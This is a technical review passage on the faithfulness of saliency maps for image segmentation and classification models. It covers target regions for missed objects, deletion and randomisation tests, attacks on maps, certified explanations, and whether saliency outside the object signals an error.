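A positive logit means "object", so the model finds pixel 1 and misses pixel 2. Assume that it correctly labels pixel 3 as background. The gradient of g(1) is (2, 0, 1) and the gradient of g(2) is (0, 1, −3). Adding the gradients for the pixels in each region gives three maps:

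| Target region | Output pixels | Value at pixel 1 | Value at pixel 2 | Value at pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted mask | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| True mask | 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Missed area | 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 |

Pixel 3 supports the prediction in the map for the predicted mask but counts against the object in the map for the true mask. Setting pixel 3 to 0 confirms that it causes the miss, because the logits become 2 and 1 and the model finds the whole object. The two maps are consistent, since pixel 3 helps the model find pixel 1 and stops it from finding pixel 2. But the map for the predicted mask alone does not show why half the object is missing.

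The same reasoning applies to any image. Let H be the pixels that the model labels correctly as the object, M the object's missed pixels, and F the pixels that it falsely labels as the object. The predicted mask consists of H and F, and the true mask of H and M, so

G_predicted = G_H + G_F

G_true = G_H + G_M

G_true − G_predicted = G_M − G_F

If the mask is perfect, M and F are empty and the maps are identical. Tests on well-segmented images therefore cannot show which target region is better for studying failures.

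Even when the true mask is available, it is not always the best choice of pixels to sum over. If a model finds 1,800 pixels of an object and misses 200, nine tenths of the terms in the sum come from pixels it got right. A pixel's influences on different logits can also cancel. Suppose the second logit were x₂ − x₃ − 2, which is still −2. Pixel 3 would then raise one logit and lower the other by the same amount, so its value in the map for the true mask would be 0. Separate maps for H, M and F avoid both problems.

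### How signs and scores change the answer

Saliency maps for missed objects should keep the signs of their values, because a negative value can mark the cause of the miss, as it does at pixel 3 in the example. Common ways of drawing maps remove negative values. Gipiškis plotted absolute values in his gradient maps. Over the true mask, that would turn (2, 1, −2) into (2, 1, 2), and pixel 3 would look as helpful as pixel 1. Grad-CAM and its variants set negative values to zero. If the image itself served as the feature map, Seg-XRes-CAM with a window of one pixel would give (2, 1, 0), hiding the cause of the error.

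The choice of reference mask for the Dice score has a similar effect. Gipiškis compares each new mask with the annotator's mask. In the example, Dice starts at 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67, and rises to 1 when a patch sets pixel 3 to 0. Hasany and colleagues, in their version of RISE, compare each new mask with the model's original mask. Dice then starts at 1 and falls to 0.67 when the patch covers pixel 3, because the mask now includes a pixel that it lacked before. The improvement therefore lowers the score, and the map marks pixel 3 as important for the segmentation. Covering pixel 1 changes neither score, since its logit only falls from 3 to 1 and the pixel stays in the mask.

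When the model finds an object but labels it wrongly, a map of either class alone can mislead. If the model labels a sheep as a dog, its choice depends on the difference between the two logits at each pixel. An image feature that raises both logits equally will look important in the map for dog, even though it doesn't affect the choice. A better target is the sum of g_dog − g_sheep over the sheep's pixels, because its gradient shows what favoured the wrong label over the right one. Computing it again requires knowing the right label.

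### Objects that the model misses entirely

If the model misses every pixel of an object and finds no other object of the same class, the predicted mask for that class is empty. The sum over an empty mask is 0 whatever the image contains, so its gradient is 0 everywhere and the map is blank. Ablation-CAM divides 0 by 0, and MiSuRe has no pixels to start from. If the model finds other objects of the class, the map explains those instead.

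When a model misses an object, a user can still compute a saliency map for the class it assigned instead, such as "road" for a pedestrian. But a distant pedestrian covering 2,000 pixels of an 800,000-pixel road region contributes only about 0.25% of the summed class score that the map explains. To explain the miss, the user has to compute the map for the pedestrian's own pixels, and the predicted mask does not show where they are.

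Spagnolo and colleagues deal with this problem most directly. They trained a 3D U-Net to find the lesions of multiple sclerosis in brain scans, then computed a map for each object separately. For lesions that the model had found, and for false ones, the target region was the predicted lesion. For the 789 lesions it had missed entirely, they used the clinicians' outlines. They also placed spheres at random in tissue without lesions. The median peak of the saliency map, computed on the main type of scan, differed between the groups:

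| Target region | Number | Median peak saliency |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions the model found | 3,050 | 2.00 |
| False lesions | 1,818 | 1.63 |
| Missed lesions | 789 | 1.20 |
| Random tissue without lesions | 1,010 | 0.47 |

Missed lesions thus had a median peak about 2.6 times as high as that of random tissue, so the logits there were clearly sensitive to the image. The researchers suggest that such values could help identify errors. But the two groups can overlap even when their medians differ clearly, and random tissue is an easier comparison than healthy spots that resemble a lesion and that the model correctly ignored. The result also depends on knowing where the missed lesions were, and the researchers say that in practice some outside input would have to select the region.

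They propose using a neurologist or a map of the model's uncertainty to supply the target region for a saliency map. A second model could also supply it. *MISeg-Agent* (2026) predicts, from a scan and its mask alone, which voxels the mask has missed and which it has wrongly included. It is designed to suggest corrections for a user to approve, but the predicted missed voxels could also serve as the target region.

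Estimates of where a mask is wrong may fail on the same objects as the segmentation model. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) uses an additional network to estimate where a mask is likely to be wrong. In one of its worst cases, the segmentation model missed a small lesion entirely, and the estimated risk was only slightly raised there. A threshold low enough to catch the lesion would also have flagged a large part of the image. A single case chosen for its severity does not show how often this happens, but a saliency map most needs to be supplemented by a separate error estimate when a small object is missing from the mask.

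A person who notices that the model missed an object can draw around it to supply the region, and the saliency map can then help explain the error. Without this help, a deployed system can explain only the masks that the model produced.

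## When a saliency map is distorted, and how to test it

A saliency map can look wrong even when the user has chosen a sensible target region. Suppose a model labels a dog correctly, but the map for the mask highlights the grass around it. The map is accurate if the model relied on the grass, which is bad evidence for a dog, but inaccurate if the model relied on the dog's fur. An accurate map can also mislead a viewer who takes a highlighted dog as proof that the outline is correct. Strictly speaking, a map is distorted only when it misrepresents what the model used, and faithfulness tests measure only this kind of error.

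An odd-looking saliency map can mean that the model used poor evidence or that the map is distorted, and the two problems need different fixes. If a model relies on grass to identify dogs, training it on pictures of dogs on other surfaces may help, but this won't correct a saliency method that highlights the wrong places. The two problems are harder to tell apart on natural adversarial examples. A model that makes a serious error has probably used some poor evidence, so an odd-looking map is a weaker sign of distortion there than on a photograph the model gets right.

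### The badly segmented peach

The badly segmented peach shows the difficulty. Its Ablation-CAM map marked the pit but not the suture line, and Gipiškis takes this to mean that the error occurred because the network failed to detect the line. If he is right, the map is faithful and the fault is in the network.

The line could also be dark because of how he computed the map. He summed the logits over the predicted mask alone, which left out the part of the line that the network missed. He had also merged the pit and the suture line into one class, so most of the total could come from the pit. A feature map that responded to the line but hardly affected the pit's logits would then get a weight near zero, and the line would stay dark even if the network had picked up some trace of it.

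The low resolution of the Ablation-CAM map adds to the doubt. The map had 24 by 24 positions for a 192 by 192 pixel image, so each position covered 8 by 8 pixels, which is coarse for a thin line. A U-Net also passes fine detail from its earlier layers directly to the layers that draw the mask, and a map of the last encoder layer misses that detail. The gradient map is also ambiguous. It was more scattered than for well-segmented fruit, which may mean that the network drew on many weak cues or only that the gradients were noisy.

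One image is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, because the line would be dark whether the network didn't use it or the method failed to detect that use. To test this, a researcher could cover the line in the photograph, then cover an equally large strip elsewhere as a control, and compare the logits along the line. If covering the line makes no more difference than covering the other strip, the network wasn't using the line and the map is right. If covering the line lowers the logits much further, the network was using the line and the map failed to show it.

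Gipiškis did a similar test inside the network. On one peach, he blanked the feature maps either along the cutting line or in the background, and blanking the line changed the segmentation more. Repeating this on many peaches with good and bad masks would show whether the network responds less to the lines it misses.

### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion test extends this kind of experiment to a whole map. The researcher covers the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few per cent at a time, and records the probability p of the class after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop early. The score is the area under the curve, where s is the share of the image covered so far:

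Area = ∫₀¹ p(s) ds

A low area is good. The insertion test instead starts with an empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a faithful map should raise the probability quickly and give a high area.

Gipiškis drew deletion curves for segmentation, using one photograph of an aeroplane and one of a dog. With black patches of 10 by 10 pixels, the aeroplane's logits fell to zero once he had covered 20 to 30% of the image. The curves also depended on things other than the saliency map. With patches of 50 by 50 pixels, grey ones made the curve fall more sharply than black or white ones. The dog's curve fell faster than the aeroplane's, perhaps because the dog took up less of the picture. The area under the curve is therefore hard to compare between photographs, even with the same model and method.

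The test can also fail when features interact. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that needs only one of two features. If a model recognises a sheep from either its head or its fleece, covering the head changes nothing while the fleece is visible, so the test would count the head as useless even though the model was using it.

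### How the removal method changes the result

As with occlusion maps, covering pixels creates unfamiliar pictures, and a model's confidence may collapse because of the covering itself. To measure this effect in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They then ran deletion tests on 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced its pixels with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, where the black and white values were outside the range of the scans. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch.

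| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

The figures are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better. With black patches, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. A researcher who tried only black patches might have concluded that none of the maps was any good.

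Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of the methods changes with how patches are removed. This is less certain for the top two methods, whose margins of error overlap in every column. The smaller differences between methods under black patches are firmer evidence that the choice of removal matters.

The choice of class also had a large effect. When the researchers averaged each Grad-CAM map over all three classes, its area under attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random baseline of 0.512. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from explaining one class. How a map looked was a poor guide to its score, since all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in an example malignant scan.

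Attention masking does not carry over easily to segmentation. A standard U-Net has no attention to mask, and a segmentation transformer still has to label the pixels of a patch after the researcher removes it.

Retraining is another way to deal with unfamiliar pictures. The researcher covers the highest-ranked pixels in all the training images, trains a new network on the result, and checks how much accuracy falls. Poolpol and colleagues report that in an earlier benchmark of this kind, several methods performed about as well as a random ranking. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the new network may reach the same accuracy with a different feature, which would make a correct map of the old network look wrong. Natural adversarial examples pose a further problem, because the error belongs to a particular network and retraining replaces that network.

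### Why failed images are harder to test

A deletion curve usually tracks one class, and on a failed image the true and predicted classes give very different curves. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.90 on an easy photograph and 0.10 on a hard one. With an informative map, the probability falls in a straight line to zero by the time half the pixels are covered. With a random order, it reaches zero only at the end. The areas are:

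| Order of removal | Easy photograph | Hard photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Informative map | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Random | 0.450 | 0.050 |

The random order on the hard photograph scores far better than the informative map on the easy one. If the curve never rises, the area under it on the hard photograph cannot exceed 0.10, whichever map is used. ImageNet-A is an extreme case because its 15% limit makes every true-class curve start at 0.15 or lower for the two networks used as filters.

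Comparing the map with a random order on the same photograph removes this effect. In the example, the informative map halves the area in both cases. But the ratio is less reliable on the hard photograph, because small fluctuations change it more when the probabilities are low.

The curve can also rise. Suppose the model again labels a sheep on a beach as a dog because of the sand, this time with a probability of 0.80 for dog and 0.10 for sheep. A faithful map for dog ranks the sand first. Covering the sand lowers the probability of dog, as it should, but may raise the probability of sheep to 0.60. Someone who tracked the sheep class would see a large area under the curve and conclude that the map was bad. Anyone studying failed images therefore has to state which class the map explains and which class the curve tracks. Poolpol and colleagues note that the choice between predicted and true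 class can affect the result. Their own classifier was wrong on about 43% of the test scans, yet in describing their method they refer only to "confidence" and don't name the class.

If photographs were filtered to keep only those a network got wrong, changing them cannot lower its accuracy on them. Covering even a random region will sometimes correct the prediction. Covering the region that a map highlights therefore provides evidence for the map only if it corrects predictions more often than covering random regions of the same size.

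In segmentation, the researcher also has to keep the target region fixed while covering pixels. If the curve showed the average probability within the model's own mask, the mask could shrink to its most confident pixels, and the average might rise while the object was disappearing. The benchmark by Sakib and colleagues avoids this by using the annotator's mask, but it covers pixels only inside that mask, so a map gets no credit for finding a cause elsewhere in the picture.

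### Randomised networks and shifted inputs

One test, parameter randomisation, does not require removing anything from the photograph. A researcher replaces the network's learned parameters with random ones and computes the map again. If the map stays much the same, it cannot be showing what the network learned. Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Is your explanation stable?*, describe earlier experiments in which many methods kept highlighting edges as the network became increasingly random. According to Gipiškis, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed such a test in classification.

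Passing the randomisation test shows only that the map depends on the network, not that the map is right. In segmentation, a map can also easily pass for the wrong reason. A randomised network predicts a different mask, so a map computed over the predicted mask will change just because its target region has moved. To rule this out, the researcher would need to use the same region before and after randomisation.

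The opposite kind of test changes something that should not affect the map. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a constant m to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it. A unit in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w is its weights and b its bias. If the new bias is b − w·m, the shift has no effect:

w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

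Everything after the first layer, including the output, is then identical. For example, a unit with one weight of 2, a bias of 0 and an input of 0.5 outputs 1. After a shift of −1, the input is −0.5 and the bias is 2, so the unit still outputs 1. The gradient is 2 in both cases. But some methods multiply the gradient by the input, so their result changes from 1 to −1 even though the output is the same.

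The researchers tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Plain gradients gave identical maps for both versions, but gradients multiplied by the input gave different ones. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of another method, passed or failed along with that method. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one, passed if the reference used the darkest value in the data. It failed if the reference was all zeros, because zero meant black in one version and white in the other. When the researchers added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, integrated gradients failed with every reference they tried, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps.

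Occlusion has the same weakness. A patch of zeros may be black, white or the average colour, depending on how the developer scaled the images, so anyone comparing occlusion maps from two segmentation models has to check that the patches look the same. The test works on any image, whether or not the prediction is right, so it is suitable for natural adversarial examples. But it detects only one kind of fault, and plain gradients can pass it and still be too noisy to use.

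### Planted features with a known effect

A stronger test would compare the map with what the model used. This is normally impossible, but Zhou and colleagues built training sets in which only one feature predicted the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that species no longer predicted the label. They then added an artefact only to the photographs with one of the labels. The artefact was a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or hue, and it affected only part of the picture. A classifier that scores well above 50% on new photographs must be using the artefact.

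The test then measures the share of a map that falls in the altered region F:

Share(F) = Σ_{i∈F} |s_i| / Σ_i |s_i|

Here s_i is the value of the map at pixel i. For a nearly perfect classifier, the share should be close to 100%, whatever the size of the region. The researchers trained 100 classifiers, and 70% of them reached an accuracy above 95%. They tested five methods on these, and none consistently came near 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would have scored 40%.

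The methods also found the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence. A classifier can choose the other label because the watermark is missing, but then the picture contains nothing to highlight. Segmentation has a similar difficulty when a model misses an object because an expected feature is missing.

Planting a feature does not guarantee that the model will rely on it. Zhou and colleagues criticise an earlier study that gave dogs and birds different backgrounds and assumed that the classifier must be using the background. When they trained a model on that data, it could recognise the animals from either the background or the foreground alone. Reassigning the labels prevents the model from relying on the foreground alone.

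A segmentation version could shuffle the dog and sheep labels in the training masks and put a small mark beside every object labelled dog. If the network learned the new labels, the saliency map for an object's pixels should highlight the place beside that object. The artificial images would not be natural adversarial examples, but the test would show whether a saliency method can find a cause outside the object.

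### Two attacks on segmentation maps

Gipiškis approached the reliability of maps from another direction, by attacking them. In his first experiment the attack aimed at the mask. He took 25 photographs of peaches and used an existing attack to move the predicted cutting line up, down, left or right, one pixel further each time, without changing its area. He then computed a gradient map for each altered photograph and compared it with the original map by structural similarity (SSIM). For two maps with means μ₁ and μ₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and covariance σ₁₂,

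SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂))

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. If two maps have the same mean and variance, the score is roughly their correlation.

Most of the maps scored between 0.1 and 0.3, so they had little in common with the originals. Similarity tended to fall as the line moved further. Scores were much higher after thresholding each map to two values, which removes most of the detail that could differ.

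These low scores do not show that the maps were distorted, because the attack moved the mask, and with it the target region, so a faithful map should change too. Gipiškis also did not report how similar the maps would have been after random noise of the same strength. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the change came from the new position of the line and how much from the general instability of gradients.

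The second attack aimed at the map and tried to leave the mask alone. It adjusted the photograph step by step to reduce a weighted sum of three squared distances:

L = γ₁‖M_target − M(x′)‖² + γ₂‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² + γ₃‖x − x′‖²

Here x is the original photograph, x′ the altered one, M the saliency map and g the model's output. The first term pushes the map towards one the attacker has chosen. The second keeps the output close to the original output, and the third keeps the altered photograph close to the original photograph. The weights γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃ set the importance of each term.

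To change a gradient map, an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient. Many networks use ReLU units, which are piecewise linear, so their second derivative is zero almost everywhere and is no use to the attacker. Gipiškis replaced these units with a smooth approximation while the attack was running.

He tested the attack on 30 randomly selected images. Leaving out the terms that protect the output and the photograph shows what they contributed:

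| Images | Terms used | Distance from chosen map | Change in output | Change in photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaches | Map only | 3.73 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 × 10⁻³ | 6.28 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Peaches | All three | 3.79 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.07 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.98 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Drone photographs | Map only | 3.15 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.58 × 10⁻³ | 5.70 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Drone photographs | All three | 5.59 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.22 × 10⁻⁶ |

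On the peach images, protecting the output made the change in it about 65 times smaller, and the maps still came almost as close to their targets. On the drone photographs, the change in output was about 310 times smaller, but the maps ended up 77% further from their targets. The table doesn't give the distances before the attack or the number of successes, so a success rate can't be calculated from it. In some cases the attack also left visible distortions near the corners, which defeats its purpose.

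### What the attacks prove about natural images

The second attack proves that a map and an output can come apart. A one-dimensional function shows how this is possible:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. Moving x from 0 to 0.00314 changes the output by about 0.003 and the slope from 11 to −9. Both slopes are correct at their own points. The distortion arises when someone takes the slope at one point to show what the function depends on over a wider range.

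The attack searched for one particular change out of a vast number, so it does not prove that ordinary photographs have this effect. A peach image of 192 by 192 pixels has 110,592 colour values, and in a space with that many dimensions a random change typically has only 0.3% of its length in any given direction. A random change would have to be over 300 times as large as the attack's to push the map as far in the same direction. However, natural changes such as a new camera angle are not random, and may push in a harmful direction more often.

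Comparing neighbouring video frames could show whether the saliency map sometimes jumps to a different part of the picture while the mask stays the same, even though no attacker has altered the images.

Gan and colleagues note that gradient methods can give drastically different maps for similar images. LIME, which explains a prediction by hiding random parts of the image, can even give different maps for the same image when run twice. Some of the difference between a map for an easy photograph and one for a hard photograph may therefore be due to chance.

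MeTFA measures how much a saliency map varies by adding noise to the image many times and computing a map for each noisy copy. It then counts how often each pixel scores above a chosen threshold. If a pixel's median score were at the threshold, each copy would have a 50% chance of exceeding it, and at least 9 out of 10 copies would do so only about 1.1% of the time. A pixel that scores above it that often is therefore unlikely to owe its high score to chance.

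Gan and colleagues also tried MeTFA on maps that show which surroundings a segmentation model depends on. With it, the maps marked far smaller areas and kept more than 99% of their faithfulness. But a stable map is not necessarily faithful, since a method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable whatever the model depended on.

### Certified explanations

A certificate offers a guarantee against small changes, including those an attacker has chosen. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) simplify a saliency map by marking the top K% of its pixels as important and the rest as unimportant. They make 100 copies of the photograph, add random noise to each, and mark each copy's map in the same way. If a pixel gets the same mark in clearly more than a share τ of the copies, they certify it. Otherwise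 they give no verdict.

A certified pixel keeps its mark under any change to the photograph whose total size stays below

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With the usual settings of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.15 × 0.674, or about 0.10. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

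This radius is small. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.10 spread evenly over the image alters each value by 0.00026, far less than one step of an ordinary 256-level image. A natural change that altered the values by a typical 0.01 would have a size of 3.9, well outside the guarantee. The attacks by Gipiškis probably lie outside it too, since his average change on the same scale is about 0.47 for the peaches and 1.5 for the drone photographs. A larger radius is possible, but for most methods fewer pixels then qualify.

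The guarantee also doesn't show that the map is right. Anani and colleagues tested this with grids of four photographs from different classes, in which a good map for one class should highlight the matching photograph. Plain gradients taken at the last layer of a ResNet-18 were among the most certifiable maps but located the right photograph no better than chance, because they formed nearly the same grid pattern every time. Plain gradients taken at the input located it well, but almost none of their pixels could be certified. RISE and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, gave the best balance between certifiability and locating the right photograph.

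The grid pattern also exposed a fault in the deletion test. Removing the pixels it marked made the classifier's confidence drop steeply, which would normally suggest that the map was faithful. Anani and colleagues suspect that the pattern of holes disrupted the classifier but was unrelated to the evidence it had used.

All these results are for classifiers, on 100 ImageNet photographs drawn from those that two networks had classified correctly with high confidence. ImageNet-A's photographs were chosen in nearly the opposite way. On a photograph near the border between two classes, the noise might change the prediction from one noisy copy to the next, and fewer pixels might qualify.

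The method should extend to segmentation, because the guarantee requires only a procedure that turns an image into a map. The researcher would have to fix the target region in advance, or the noise would change what the map explains. Even then, the map of a natural adversarial example could be certified as stable and still be wrong.

### A test on hard photographs

To test whether saliency maps are less faithful on natural adversarial examples, a researcher could pair each example with a photograph that the same model segments correctly, showing an object of the same class and similar size. In both images, the map would explain the model's output at the object's pixels. Where the model gave the object a wrong class, the map would explain the wrong class's logit minus the right class's logit. On the easy photograph, it would explain the right class's logit minus the next-highest logit.

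The researcher would then remove pixels from each photograph in the order given by the map, do the same in random orders, and compare the results. If the map's advantage over random removal were consistently smaller on the hard photographs, the maps would be less faithful there. This result would be more convincing if it held for several ways of removing pixels, and if repeating the maps with a little noise showed that the difference was larger than chance. If the advantage were the same on both kinds of photograph, odd-looking maps on the hard ones would more likely mean that the model used bad evidence than that the maps were distorted.

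## Whether saliency outside the object signals an error

People who read saliency maps often distrust a prediction if the strongest regions of the map lie outside the object. For example, a map for "dog" that highlights the grass suggests that the model has learned to rely on grass. If this rule worked, people could use it to detect natural adversarial examples without knowing the correct label.

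Gipiškis says only that saliency outside the object "might signal" a problem, and cites *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (2019), in which Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues introduced an early saliency method for segmentation. They make a stronger claim, that salient regions largely outside an object "would strongly indicate" an adversary or a misguided prediction. But they include it in a list of possible future uses in their conclusion, and did not test it.

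Hoyer and colleagues were thinking of adversarial patches, conspicuous patterns that an attacker places beside an object. The rule makes sense for patches because the cause of the error is outside the object, but less so for a faint perturbation spread over the whole picture. An attacker who can also steer the saliency map, as Gipiškis did, could move the highlights back onto the object. Natural adversarial examples involve no attacker, so saliency outside the object can only point to a misguided prediction.

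*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (Moayeri, 2022) sorts images by how well their saliency maps match the object, with the more modest aim of finding which background features a classifier uses. A classifier can use these features and still label the image correctly.

### What the rule assumes

The rule that saliency outside the object signals an error assumes that the map is faithful, that correct predictions rest on the object itself, and that the user knows the object's outline. The first assumption often fails, since a noisy or unfaithful map can highlight places that the model did not use.

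The third holds in a test set, where annotators have drawn the outline. In everyday use there is only the predicted mask, which is least reliable when the model fails badly. If the model finds only half of a bus, any saliency on the other half counts as outside, even though it is good evidence. If the model labels a shadow "person" and the map highlights the shadow, all the saliency falls inside the predicted mask, so the rule does not flag the error. The rule is easiest to apply when the outline is right and the class is wrong, as in many of the failures Achara and colleagues found.

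The object's size also matters. If an object covers 5% of the picture, a random map puts 95% of its saliency outside, so a fixed limit such as "more than half outside" would flag most small objects. A fairer measure divides the share of saliency inside the object by the object's share of the picture. A map with 30% of its saliency on that small object scores 6, while one with 60% on an object that fills half the picture scores 1.2.

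Most of the evidence concerns the second premise, that correct predictions rest on the object itself.

### Heatmaps for ImageNet-A

Some of the heatmaps that Hendrycks and colleagues print beside ImageNet-A photographs suggest that a misleading background led to the misclassification, which fits the rule that saliency outside the object signals an error. The researchers also mention that classifiers associate leaf-covered branches with the white-headed capuchin monkey.

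However, the heatmaps cannot test whether saliency outside the object signals an error. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that the networks used as filters misclassified, so for those networks every map accompanies an error, whatever it highlights. A test would also need maps for photographs that the same networks classify correctly. For example, if a network recognises cows by green pasture, the filter removes the pictures in which the pasture led to the right answer and keeps those in which the background misled the network, even though the map could highlight the background in both.

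The rule would also miss some errors. When a network wrongly predicts "harvestman" because of thin radiating lines, those lines may be part of the object, and a faithful saliency map would then highlight the object.

*Spurious ImageNet*, a dataset introduced in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), contains real photographs that show a spurious cue without the object it usually accompanies. By design, a classifier that names the absent object is wrong and must be using something else in the picture. These cues heavily influenced all the tested models trained only on the standard ImageNet. But when the object is present, the same cue can support a correct answer, so the saliency map alone would not distinguish a correct answer from an error.

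### Hard ImageNet

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi) provides object outlines and many correct predictions, both of which the ImageNet-A heatmaps lack. It builds on *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), which looked for spurious features in a standard ResNet-50. Adding slight noise to the fingers in photographs of band-aids cut the network's accuracy on that class by 41.54%. Accuracy fell by 46.15% for space bars when the noise was on the surrounding keys, and by 32.31% for plates when it was on the food. Many correct predictions had therefore depended on things outside the object.

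A follow-up project examined the five internal features that contributed most to each ImageNet class and labelled each as essential or spurious. Most were essential, but for 15 classes all five were spurious. Hard ImageNet consists of these classes, which include dog sled, ski, snorkel, seat belt, hockey puck, balance beam and howler monkey. It has 19,097 training images and 750 validation images.

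Paid online workers outlined the objects. To qualify, they had to reach an IoU of at least 0.65 on a trial set with one image per class. They averaged 0.76 on hidden checks during the work. Five workers outlined each validation image, and a majority vote decided each pixel's label.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT transformer, both pretrained on ImageNet, after training a new final layer to choose among the 15 classes:

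| Measurement on Hard ImageNet | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original images | 94.25% | 96.79% |
| Accuracy with the object greyed out | 75.94% | 84.22% |
| Accuracy with a grey box over the object | 69.39% | 80.48% |
| Accuracy with the box filled with nearby background | 67.38% | 81.15% |
| Relative foreground sensitivity (weaker noise) | −0.18 | −0.19 |
| IoU between the Grad-CAM map and the object | 18.44% | 20.90% |

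The background alone was usually enough for the right label, whereas guessing among 15 classes would score 6.7%. Greying out the object leaves its silhouette, but the boxes remove that too. Relative foreground sensitivity compares the harm from noise on the object with the harm from equal noise on the background, and the negative values mean that noise on the background did more harm.

These results contradict the second premise. The classifiers were right at least 94% of the time, although their maps overlapped poorly with the objects. A rule that flagged poor overlap would flag many correct predictions.

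The low IoU exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the objects are small and Grad-CAM maps are coarse. If an object covers 2% of a picture and the map highlights a patch that contains it and covers 10%, the IoU is only 0.20, even if the network used only the object. The noise and removal tests don't depend on the map, so they are better evidence that the network used the background.

The object's position also matters, because the usual preprocessing crops an image to its centre, which removes the object completely from some Hard ImageNet pictures. A correct answer can then come only from the surroundings. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that ImageNet favours large, centred objects, and links smaller, less central ones with stronger spurious cues in the background.

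Reliance on the background does cause errors, though often on pictures other than the one being explained. Moayeri and colleagues ranked the training images of each class by the strength of their spurious cues, and a ResNet-50 was much less accurate on the lowest-ranked ones, such as skis without snow or skiers. A saliency map may highlight snow in a correctly classified picture of skis, while the misclassified pictures may have no snow to highlight. Saliency outside the object can thus warn of errors on other pictures even when the prediction for the current one is correct.

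Moving the saliency onto the object did not make the classifiers more accurate either. One remedy added noise to the backgrounds during training and penalised large gradients there. It raised the ResNet-50's IoU from 18.44% to 20.43%, but accuracy on the original images fell from 94.25% to 92.91%. The changes are small because the researchers retrained only the final layer. A classifier that relied more on the object might still do better in unfamiliar scenes.

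### How grid saliency separates an object from its context

All these results are for classifiers, which can sometimes name an object from the scene alone. Hoyer and colleagues developed grid saliency to show which surroundings a segmentation model uses to label a target region.

The method first replaces everything outside the object with a plain colour. It then looks for the smallest part of the surroundings that must return for the model to be as confident as before. If A is the target region, x the image and x_A the version that keeps only the object, a mask M with values from 0 to 1 restores parts of the context:

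p(x, M) = x ⊙ M + x_A ⊙ (1 − M)

The saliency map is the mask that minimises

λ‖M‖₁ + ‖A ⊙ max(f_c(x) − f_c(p(x, M)), 0)‖₁ / ‖A‖₁

Here f_c is the model's probability for class c at each pixel, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The first term increases with the amount of context restored. The second is the average probability still missing inside the target region.

Suppose the mask has 16 cells and each restored cell adds λ = 0.05 to the total. With no context, the average probability is 0.40 too low, so the total is 0.40. Restoring the cell with the bicycle reduces the shortfall to 0.02, for a total of 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. Restoring a second cell removes the shortfall but raises the total to 0.10. The best map therefore highlights only the cell with the bicycle.

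This kind of map can only highlight the surroundings because the object stays visible throughout, so saliency outside the object does not signal an error. An empty map means the model needed no context. If the map isn't empty, it matters what it highlights. Hoyer and colleagues also describe a version that can highlight the object, and a rule that treats saliency outside the object as a warning would have to use that version.

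### Planted context biases

To check the method, Hoyer and colleagues made 64-by-64-pixel images of a handwritten digit in front of two textures, one in the top half and one in the bottom. In the biased training sets, one digit always appeared with a particular texture. In the strong version no other digit appeared with that texture, while in the weak version others sometimes did.

U-Nets trained on the biased images segmented the biased digit worse when the textures were random, which shows that they had learned to use the texture. The researchers then measured how much of the context saliency fell in the half with the planted texture. It was over 90% for grid saliency but about 50%, no better than chance, for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

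Grid saliency detected the bias on images that followed the training pattern, where the texture was helpful. High context saliency was a sign that the network depended on the texture, and the researchers could see this without the network making any errors.

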